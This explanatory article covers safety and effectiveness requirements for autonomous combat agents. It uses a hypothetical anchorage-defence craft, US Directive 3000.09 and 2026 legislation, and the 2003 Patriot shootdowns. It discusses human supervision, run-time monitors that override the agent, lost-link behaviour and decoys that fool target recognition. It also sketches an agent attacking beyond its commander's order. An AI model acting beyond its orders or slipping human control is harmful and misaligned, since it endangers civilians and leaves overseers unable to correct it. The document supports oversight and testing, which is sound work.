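# Safety and effectiveness requirements for autonomous agents on prescribed combat missions

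## What a tactical agent is and what safety and effectiveness mean

A tactical agent is a machine that carries out a bounded combat task and chooses its own actions within a human's orders. It can be a boat, aircraft, ground vehicle or munition. A commander sets what it should achieve, what it may attack, where, and for how long. After launch, software steers it, interprets its sensor data and, if its orders allow, fires its weapons.

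Armed forces want tactical agents because jamming cuts radio links and some attacks arrive faster than a crew can respond. But the software may mistake a fishing boat for an attacker when nobody is in a position to stop it. Commanders therefore ask whether an agent is safe and effective. The everyday meanings of both words are too vague for an engineer to test against.

"Autonomous" is an even looser term. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from a US law and policy outlet, different groups use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons". The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers a workable starting point, in which autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence is one way to perform the task. Under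 that definition, a craft that runs entirely on hand-written rules can be a tactical agent, but a neural network that sharpens the picture on a human gunner's screen is not one.

### The order

A prescribed operation is a mission for which humans fix the objective, the permitted targets, the area, the time window and the stopping conditions before launch. Take an imaginary uncrewed craft that guards an anchorage full of supply ships. Its order for one evening has five parts:

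- Objective: keep uncrewed attack boats from reaching the ships.
- Permitted targets: uncrewed attack boats, and nothing else.
- Area: a square of sea 10 km on a side, around the anchorage.
- Time: 40 minutes from launch.
- Stopping condition: break off if a crewed vessel comes within 500 m of the craft or of its target.

The agent decides everything else: the patrol route, which radar contact to inspect first, how to approach, how many interceptors to use on one boat, and when to fire. An attack boat at 40 knots crosses the whole square in about eight minutes, so a raid can begin and end before anyone has drafted a new order.

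The limits on place and time also help keep the commander's risk assessment valid. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) sorted 565 concerns about autonomous systems into 13 categories, one of which is mission duration and geographic extent. They argue that a long or wide-ranging mission can invalidate the risk assessment made before it. The commander of the anchorage knows this evening's shipping traffic and weather, but that knowledge would be of little use if the craft were still hunting at dawn, when the fishing fleet goes out.

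An order can also be badly written. If the stopping condition had been only "within 500 m", the programmers would have had to guess what to measure the distance from.

### What a tactical agent is not

A remotely piloted vehicle has no crew aboard, but a person elsewhere controls it continuously. The anchorage craft would be remotely piloted if a sailor ashore controlled it with a joystick and a video feed, even with the same hull and weapons. "Uncrewed" means only that no people are aboard, so an uncrewed vehicle may or may not choose its own actions.

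With a guided missile, a person picks the target and the missile steers itself there. Some missiles need no contact after launch and switch on their seekers only in flight. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy directive on the subject, still treats these as weapons whose operator selected the target, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The boundary between a guided missile and a tactical agent therefore depends on how crews use the missile as well as how engineers built it. If a crew sends the same missile to search a wide area for whatever targets it can find, the missile is starting to do a tactical agent's job.

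Campaign-planning systems produce plans, possibly covering many units over many days, whereas a tactical agent produces movement and fire. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where planning agents fall in the Pentagon's definitions, and suggests that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon. The two kinds of system would then be harder to tell apart. For example, if a planning system sent target lists straight to the anchorage craft and no officer reviewed them, the craft would no longer be working under an order fixed by humans, even though nothing aboard it had changed.

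### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of force against one target or group of targets. For the anchorage craft it runs roughly like this.

The agent detects the boat when the radar returns an echo 6 km out, moving at 35 knots toward the ships. It identifies the boat closer in, when a camera picks up a low hull with no wheelhouse and nobody visible on deck, and the software matches the shape to a known type of attack boat. To decide whether to attack, the software must check that the target belongs to the permitted class, that it is inside the square and that the 40 minutes have not run out. It must also check the surrounding water for crewed vessels and work out whether a shot is likely to succeed. The agent attacks by manoeuvring, firing and guiding the interceptor, and it should keep checking the stopping condition for as long as it can still abort. Finally, it assesses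 whether the boat is sinking, drifting or still coming. A wrong assessment either wastes a second interceptor on a wreck or leaves a live boat 2 km from a tanker.

Engineers can automate any of these steps and have already automated some in ordinary weapons. Under the US Department of Defense directive, a weapon can find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in, and still not count as autonomous, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage.

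That step is less separable than it looks, though. Suppose a watch officer ashore must approve each attack, but sees only a box on a screen labelled "attack boat, 97%". She formally makes the decision, but the identification software's output largely determines it, and she has little information with which to catch an error.

### In the loop and on the loop

An agent with a human *in* the loop waits for approval before each engagement, while one with a human *on* the loop proceeds by itself as a person watches and can intervene. Just Security matches these roughly to the US categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

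The two arrangements differ in what happens when the officer does not respond. A craft with an officer in the loop holds fire if the officer is distracted or the radio fails, while a craft with an officer on the loop still fires if the officer is distracted. Jamming therefore makes the defence of the anchorage less effective in the first case and removes human control in the second. When contact drops, the craft follows its lost-link behaviour, which its designers have set. A commander needs to know before launch what that behaviour is, for example whether the craft will hold fire and go home or carry on under the original order.

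The same weapon can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. How much a weapon does alone therefore depends on its settings and standing procedures as much as on its technical capabilities.

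### The rules of war that bear on the order

Any such order is subject to the law of war, and three of its rules come up repeatedly. Their standard wording is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of these rules as customary international law.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. Stumborg and colleagues call the ability to recognise a surrender clearly important in many scenarios, but found it in only two of the nearly 200 documents they reviewed. The anchorage order avoids that problem by permitting only targets with nobody aboard, but it therefore depends on correctly determining whether anyone is aboard.

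Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for "excessive". In the anchorage, the commander weighed harm against advantage before launch, and the 500 m figure, a crude substitute for a judgment, is part of the result. If a ferry with 300 passengers is 600 m from an attack boat carrying a very large charge, the order permits a shot that a person on the scene might well refuse.

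Precautions are the duties to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties bind people. Stumborg and colleagues report a legal consensus that machines can never hold authority or responsibility, so they reworded their research question from "ceding" authority to "transferring" capabilities. But at minute 31, with the link down, only the craft can call off the attack. The people responsible have to design it in advance to do so, or not send it.

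An agent can also act lawfully and still exceed its order. An enemy patrol boat with a crew of six is a lawful target in wartime. If the anchorage craft sinks it, the attack may be legal, but the craft has still done something its commander did not permit.

### Effectiveness and safety as probabilities

Effectiveness is the probability that the agent achieves the ordered objective under realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts. In symbols,

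$$E(c) = P(\text{objective achieved} \mid c),$$

where $c$ stands for the conditions: visibility, sea state, jamming, the number of attackers and their tactics. "Ninety per cent effective" means nothing until someone supplies the $c$.

The enemy also chooses some of the conditions the craft faces. Suppose the craft stops 95% of raids that come across open water and 60% of those that approach from behind merchant ships. If testers split their trials evenly between the two approaches, they will report a success rate of 77.5%. An enemy who has noticed the weakness will come from behind merchant ships every time, so the craft will stop only 60% of the raids.

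Good components don't guarantee an effective system either. An accurate image classifier, for example, is little use on a craft too slow to reach the boats it has classified. The Department of Defense guidebook separates measures of performance, which suit an AI component such as the classifier, from measures of effectiveness, which apply to the complete system in its mission. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also cautions that technical scores may not directly track operational performance.

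Safety needs a different shape. The usual sense, freedom from harm, cannot apply to a machine whose job is to destroy things. What matters is harm outside the order. Call $H$ the event that the agent oversteps the limits of its order, or harms protected people or friendly forces. The agent is safe to a level $\varepsilon$ if

$$P(H \mid c) \le \varepsilon$$

for all conditions in its operating envelope, which is the set of conditions in which people have shown it to work and allow its use, and also for missions that start inside the envelope and then leave it.

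$H$ includes any unintended engagement, which is a use of force against a person or object that the commander and operator did not mean to attack. It also includes straying out of the square with weapons live. In a 2019 study for the Navy, CNA, the research centre where Stumborg and colleagues work, listed civilian casualties, fratricide and accidental escalation among the failures of military AI. Accidental escalation can happen without injuring anyone, for instance if the craft sinks a neutral country's uncrewed survey boat. Letting an attack boat through is a failure of effectiveness and does not count toward $H$.

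The clause about leaving the envelope is important. Suppose testers have shown that the craft works in visibility above 2 km, and fog comes in at minute 25. The claim of effectiveness no longer applies, because it never covered stopping attack boats in fog, but the claim of safety still does, because the fishing boats are still out there. The craft must detect the change in conditions and fall back on something harmless, such as holding fire and returning to a set point. This is hard to engineer because the camera that can no longer make out a crewed boat may be the same instrument that was meant to detect the fog.

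An $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand per mission is less strict than it sounds, because over 200 independent missions it allows about an 18% chance of at least one such event. Missions are not really independent when every craft in a fleet runs the same software, because a flaw that makes one craft misidentify a type of fishing boat will make the others misidentify it too.

### Where safety and effectiveness conflict, and where they do not

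If an agent never fires, it will never shoot a fisherman, but sailors on the supply ships may die because it will not stop an attack boat either. The US Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and explicitly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

Short of that extreme, the conflict appears in a single software setting, the level of confidence the software requires before it treats a contact as an attack boat. Two standard measures, precision and recall, describe the result. The Department of Defense's manual for testers, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines precision as the share of the model's positive identifications that are correct, and recall as the share of the real cases that the model finds.

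Suppose that over many evenings the craft meets 50 attack boats and 950 other vessels. On a low setting, it flags 48 of the attack boats and 12 of the others, for a recall of 96% and a precision of 80%. On a high setting, it flags 40 attack boats and one other vessel, so recall falls to 80% and precision rises to about 98%. The high setting flags 11 fewer innocent vessels but misses 8 more attack boats. Engineers can't determine which setting is right. A commander must choose, within the law, based on what is in the ships the craft is protecting and who else is on the water.

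If a better thermal camera lets the craft flag 48 attack boats and only one other vessel, both measures improve. Misidentification harms both safety and effectiveness. If the craft carries four interceptors and fires one at a harbour pilot's launch, it endangers the launch's crew and wastes a quarter of its ammunition. Much of the apparent conflict between the two comes from poor sensing and shrinks as sensing improves. Some conflict will remain, because someone must always choose a setting and the enemy will try to make attack boats look like something else.

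Trust also links safety and effectiveness. CNA warns against both over-trusting the technology and refusing to use it. A craft that officers won't use is ineffective, however well it performs in tests. CNAS adds that tactics a system learned in training may improve its performance but make operators reluctant to use it if they can't understand why it acts as it does.

### Controllability, predictability and assurance

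Controllability is a human's ability to direct, correct or stop the agent in time to change the outcome. Suppose the officer on the loop has a stop button, and a crewed launch crosses the 500 m line just as the craft fires. She needs 15 seconds to notice and 10 to decide, and the satellite link adds 5 more. If the interceptor reaches its target in 20 seconds, the stop command arrives 10 seconds late, so she has no control over that shot even though the button works.

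Predictability is the degree to which trained people can foresee what the agent will do, and the limits of what it might do, in given conditions. An agent can be predictable even when nobody can control it. If the craft is programmed to attack anything inside the square that moves faster than 25 knots, and its radio is then jammed, its operators know it will attack a police launch that comes through at 30 knots, but they can't stop it.

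The reverse is also possible. A craft using a steering program learned in simulation might occasionally loop behind an anchored tanker for no reason anyone can identify, while the officer has a fast link and faces a slow-moving enemy. She can halt every odd manoeuvre, but only by watching the craft constantly, which largely defeats the purpose of delegating the task.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the agent will meet its requirements in use. A prototype might respond instantly to commands and behave just as its crew expects on ten calm afternoons. It would be controllable and predictable in those conditions, but without evidence about night, jamming or heavy traffic, the crew's confidence that it will meet its requirements in use would not yet be justified. Assurance can also exist where prediction fails. The Department of Defense manual describes AI models as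 often stochastic, meaning that people can analyse their behaviour statistically without being able to predict it precisely. Thousands of representative trials could support a bound on how often the craft attacks the wrong vessel, even if no one could predict its next turn and no link existed to stop it. Such a bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

Gathering the evidence involves two checks. Verification tests whether the system meets its specification, for example whether the craft breaks off at 500 m. Validation tests whether the specification is right for the task, for example whether 500 m is far enough given the size of the explosion. A craft can pass verification and still fail validation. Engineers set out the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it. They bear more responsibility for safety than they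 would with a crewed boat because, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, taking the human out of control shifts that responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

Run-time assurance shifts some of the burden to a simpler, trusted system that monitors the agent during operation and overrides it before it breaks a limit. On the anchorage craft, a small separate program with a clock and a satellite receiver could cut power to the launcher whenever the craft leaves the square or the 40 minutes run out, whatever the main software is doing. Jamming of the satellite signal would complicate this, but the check itself is short enough for a person to read line by line. A program that enforced the 500 m rule would not be simple, because it would have to recognise a crewed vessel in the dark, among other boats.

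## US Directive 3000.09: the requirements an autonomous weapon must meet

The US Department of Defense sets its requirements for machines like the anchorage craft in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and replaced with a more detailed version in January 2023. The directive sets out what a weapon with autonomous functions must be able to do, how developers must test it and which officials must approve it, but it bans no type of weapon. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can change it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the president ordered a rewrite, but by early December the department did not appear to have published one.

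### The requirements and the evidence for them

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons met its requirements. In the 2023 version, it wrote that the same measures would "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since no finite set of trials can rule out a failure, but the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It ties the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and reviewers have to decide what evidence is enough for a particular weapon.

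A weapon must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". "As anticipated" implies that somebody records a prediction before the trial. If the anchorage craft stops every attack boat by ramming it, when its engineers expected it to fire interceptors, it has been effective but has failed this requirement. Good evidence would come from trials in which a separate team plays the enemy, chooses its own tactics and has a few days between rounds to study what worked. The team might approach behind merchant ships, or prop up a dummy in a lifejacket on deck so that the craft mistakes the boat for a crewed one and breaks off. Because the countermeasures have to be "practicable", testers need not prepare for equipment that no enemy could field, but the dummy still counts because lifejackets are easy to buy.

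The craft must also finish each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Testers should concentrate on cases close to the limits. They could have an attack boat flee toward the edge of the square from 200 m inside it. At 35 knots the boat will be out in 11 seconds, but an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach it, so the craft should not fire. Or they could start a raid at minute 39 with the radio jammed, so that the craft can't contact an operator and must break off when the time runs out. Reviewers would want to know where each interceptor ended up as well as where the craft was.

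Robustness means minimising both the probability and the consequences of failures, which the directive defines broadly to include operator mistakes, coding errors, jamming, decoys, supply-chain sabotage and unforeseen situations. Testers can gather evidence by deliberately feeding the craft a false satellite position, smearing salt on its camera or trying to break into its software, then checking that it ends up in a harmless state each time. Probability and consequences need separate arguments. A better camera makes misidentification less likely, while loading four interceptors instead of forty limits the damage if it still happens. Showing that the smaller load limits damage takes almost no testing.

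Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand. The interface could, for example, show which actions the operator must perform and which the machine will perform by itself. Operators also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers would do better to use ordinary watch officers who are tired and have several craft to supervise, since a demonstration by the engineers who built the craft would be weak evidence. They can freeze a simulated raid, ask an officer what the craft will do next and compare her answer with what it does. They can also time how long she takes to notice a fault and shut down the launcher. None of this requires a permanent radio link, and the department can approve a weapon that operates out of contact.

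After the main operational test, developers must retest further changes to check that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The directive describes a weapon's behaviour in terms of operating states. The anchorage craft might have five: patrol, inspect, attack, hold fire and return. A table called the state transition matrix records which state can follow which. If an update let the craft go straight from holding fire to attacking, without inspecting the target again, it would change only one of the table's 25 entries but might require a new operational test of the whole system. The evidence would come from comparing the old and new software on the same scenarios and running new trials of the altered behaviour.

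This scheme suits hand-written rules better than neural networks. Retraining the craft's image classifier could change which boats it attacks without changing any of the 25 entries. Testers would have to rerun their whole library of scenarios to find out whether it had.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram an AI-based weapon on new data, so that they can correct bad behaviour they discover in service. Retesting slows these corrections, but an urgent patch that stops the craft from mistaking a harbour pilot's launch for an attack boat may introduce another mistake. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor changes in its surroundings, so the craft may need retesting even if its software hasn't changed, for example when a new design of enemy boat appears or a new ferry route opens.

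### Three categories and two reviews

These requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but the level of approval depends on the weapon's category and use. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and terminate an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The watch officer's stop command can arrive after the interceptor has hit, so the craft meets this definition only if the damage from a shot already in flight is acceptable.

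Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

In the development review, officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the fielding review, developers must have demonstrated what they had only planned earlier, including the ability to correct the software quickly. Lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the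 weapon's use and surroundings. Any operational use counts as fielding, so a service can't avoid this review by calling the weapon a prototype.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which developers intend them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms locally against time-critical or saturation attacks, and select only "materiel" (equipment) as targets.
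- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, to materiel targets.

Exempt weapons do not need senior officials' approval, but they must still meet the requirements on testing, controls and retesting. The 2012 directive had no exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, and its limit on targets explicitly barred selecting humans. The current exemption is limited to materiel, but this can include targets with people aboard, because a crewed patrol boat is materiel in the ordinary military sense.

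Suppose the anchorage craft defends a naval base, supervised by an officer who can stop it in time. A month later, running the same software but with its radio off, it sails 200 km to search an enemy estuary for attack boats.

| | Defence of the base | Patrol of the estuary |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | An officer can stop each engagement in time | No contact after launch |
| Targets | Uncrewed attack boats | Uncrewed attack boats |
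| Purpose | Intercepting a fast raid on a staffed installation | Finding and sinking boats before they attack |
| Category | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon without supervision |
| Approval | Ordinary acquisition process | Senior review before development and before fielding |

The hull, software and list of targets are the same in both columns, so the directive makes regional commanders responsible for keeping an exempt weapon within its exemption. A commander who has the base-defence craft and wants to send it up the estuary must first get specific approval from the senior officials. An exempt weapon isn't necessarily low-risk, since there may well be more friendly and civilian traffic around the base than in the estuary.

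In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review requirements at the request of any of the four officials who conduct the reviews. The 2012 version of the directive excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version has no such exception, but its waiver does not affect the armed services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last.

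Congress has since required the department to disclose waivers. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the 2026 act gives the department 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver. The notice, which the committees may read after the weapon is already in use, must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state the expected duration.

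### A target group that scatters

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on the phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of target or a model of tank does not count as a group.

Suppose an operator selects a flotilla of eight attack boats and launches eight homing missiles from 12 minutes' flight away. Soon after launch the boats scatter at 35 knots, so when the missiles arrive each boat may be anywhere within 13 km of where the operator saw it. That area is about 530 square kilometres, and there may be fishing boats in it.

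One could argue that the operator selected eight particular boats, so the missiles are still semi-autonomous wherever those boats go. One could also argue that she selected a formation that no longer exists, and that the missiles are now searching for anything that resembles a certain type of boat. The directive does not settle which interpretation is right. The best test is probably whether the missile can link the boats it detects to the ones the operator chose. It can do so if a drone overhead has tracked each boat continuously and passes on the tracks. If the missile has only a stored image of the boat type, it can't distinguish the eight from a ninth boat of the same type that was never in the flotilla, so it is selecting by type and should count as autonomous.

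Crews can reduce the problem through tactics, which the directive already relies on for missiles that lock on after launch. Cutting the flight from 12 minutes to two would keep each boat within about 2.2 km, which makes the area of the circle 36 times smaller. Engineers could also program the missiles to abort if they don't find the boats roughly together, though an enemy who learned of this would scatter the boats every time.

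The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version drops this rule. A weapon designed to pick new targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous, and so would lose the semi-autonomous exemption, but designers now have to infer this from the definitions.

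### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's most general requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who interprets it as requiring broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. On this reading, a person might assess the surroundings and decide to launch the weapon, which could then operate autonomously.

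Defenders of the phrase think this flexibility is deliberate. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that searches a town need different amounts of human involvement. The gun would be useless if a person had to approve every shot, but a rule loose enough for the gun would be far too loose for the drone. Because the directive doesn't set a fixed level, officials can set one for each weapon.

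Critics such as Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, see vagueness and loopholes instead. Some of them prefer the standard of "meaningful human control". For example, the commander who studies one evening's shipping and launches one craft for 40 minutes has plainly exercised judgment, but on Sayler's reading, a commander who studies a whole gulf and launches 30 craft for a month might have done so too. The requirement to stay within the intended time and area does not rule out the month-long hunt, because the commander sets those limits. The law of war or a refusal by the senior reviewers could still rule it out.

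The critics have the stronger argument as far as engineering is concerned. A trial of the anchorage craft can easily show that it fired outside its square, but no trial could show that the level of human judgment was inappropriate. The phrase is more useful to the officials who decide which missions to allow, but outsiders then need some way to check how they apply it. Congress has been trying to get such a check. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2025 defence act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.

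### The rewrite and the 2027 defence bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, with annual reviews to follow. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment while keeping systems "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment".

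Some of its definitions could cause problems if they end up in the new directive. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but the definition doesn't require the correction to come in time to change the outcome. "Robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. A contractor might take that as a reason to keep the anchorage craft fighting in fog, even though the safe course is to hold fire.

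A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried revision. He was worried about friendly fire, civilian deaths, and enemies who might cause such accidents on purpose. If a hastily fielded American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy would have a motive to trick the weapon into doing it. At the anchorage, an enemy could drive attack boats in among the fishing fleet, hoping that the craft sinks a fishing boat. Tests against an adaptive enemy usually measure whether the enemy gets through, but Gallego's argument implies that they should also include opponents who try to cause an unintended engagement.

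Three months after the deadline, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version. Congress may know of unpublished changes, since the 2024 defence act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change. In July, Just Security argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than overhauling them. A rule for target groups that disperse would be a useful addition.

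Meanwhile the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the directive into law through its 2027 defence bill, which it finished marking up on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would require:

- supervision by human operators
- a means of intervention or termination
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
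- records of the data and logic behind target selection

It would also create a repository of incidents, including near misses, which are valuable evidence because unintended engagements should be rare. If the craft aims at a fishing boat on ten evenings and breaks off at the last moment each time, its owners learn of an important problem before anyone has died.

The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The bill divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk. The bill doesn't specify what a human must do at either level, so the phrase remains mostly as vague as before.

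The Coons-Reed bill would also make each approval lapse after three years, whereas approvals under the directive last until the weapon or its use changes substantially. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would carry out the review instead of three officials, and before fielding would only have to consult the Vice Chairman.

The Coons-Reed bill's exemptions are also broader than they look. The directive exempts the base-defence craft only from the senior review, whereas the bill would exempt it from all the law's requirements, including the duties of the department's operational test director. Only the directive would bind the craft, for as long as the department kept the directive in force.

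The estuary patrol would be a harder case because the craft, with its radio off, allows neither supervision nor manual control. The Coons-Reed bill has a special route for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary must review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable for the intended use than approved alternatives with continuous supervision, and notify the defence committees, any of which can object within 30 days. That finding would require comparative evidence, such as trials of a supervised and an unsupervised craft in the same jammed estuary. The unsupervised craft could prove safer and more reliable if the supervised one behaved badly whenever its link dropped.

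The committee's text would require the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to ensure that covered weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The armed services run much of their own testing, so a cut would not end it. But the office sets standards for realistic trials, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard. With a third of its funding, it could do less of this work, even though the bill would add to its duties.

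According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version would instead require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. These would cover the software used by the watch officer who approves each attack based on a box labelled "attack boat, 97%". Her craft is semi-autonomous under the directive, so the directive's senior review does not apply to it.

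The Senate committee's bill then stalled when the motion to take it up on the Senate floor was withdrawn on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the 2027 defence act on 8 December. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. It is unconfirmed whether negotiators kept the Senate committee's broader framework, which was still a proposal on 8 December.

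The department is meanwhile setting up a command to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo set deadlines for the command two months after Hegseth proposed it. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June, and a staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the committee's version would have some authority over testing. If Congress keeps that arrangement, the people who want to use a weapon may also help decide whether it has passed its tests.

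## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: when human supervision failed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. In its automatic mode, Patriot is roughly what the US directive calls an operator-supervised weapon. Both times, the soldiers at the controls had the power to prevent the launch.

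### What Patriot's computer decided and what its crew could stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station on a truck and several launchers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists eight launchers per battery. When the radar picks up the same object repeatedly, the computer joins the echoes into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and direction. It then classifies the track as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range rocket that comes down at several times the speed of sound) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself.

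The classification depends partly on identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery transmits a coded question, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft automatically transmits the answer. A friendly aircraft whose equipment is broken can't answer, just as an enemy missile can't.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, or put the launchers on standby so that nothing can fire. But automatic mode gives them few ways to influence the steps between detection and launch, so they must more or less accept the whole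 process or stop it.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was no friendly traffic to hit. Patriot works lower, among returning aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step.

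*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes the control station. Two soldiers sat side by side, each watching a screen on which a symbol showed how the computer had classified each track. A soldier who had time to check and a reason to doubt the symbol could press a tab to call up the flight data and see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft.

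### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They interrogated it by IFF and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, so they did. The interceptor killed both airmen instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

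The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land fit them. The inquiry board thought the Army should have based the criteria on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display. The crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying home with a failed IFF.

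The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the computer was in charge. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributing factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

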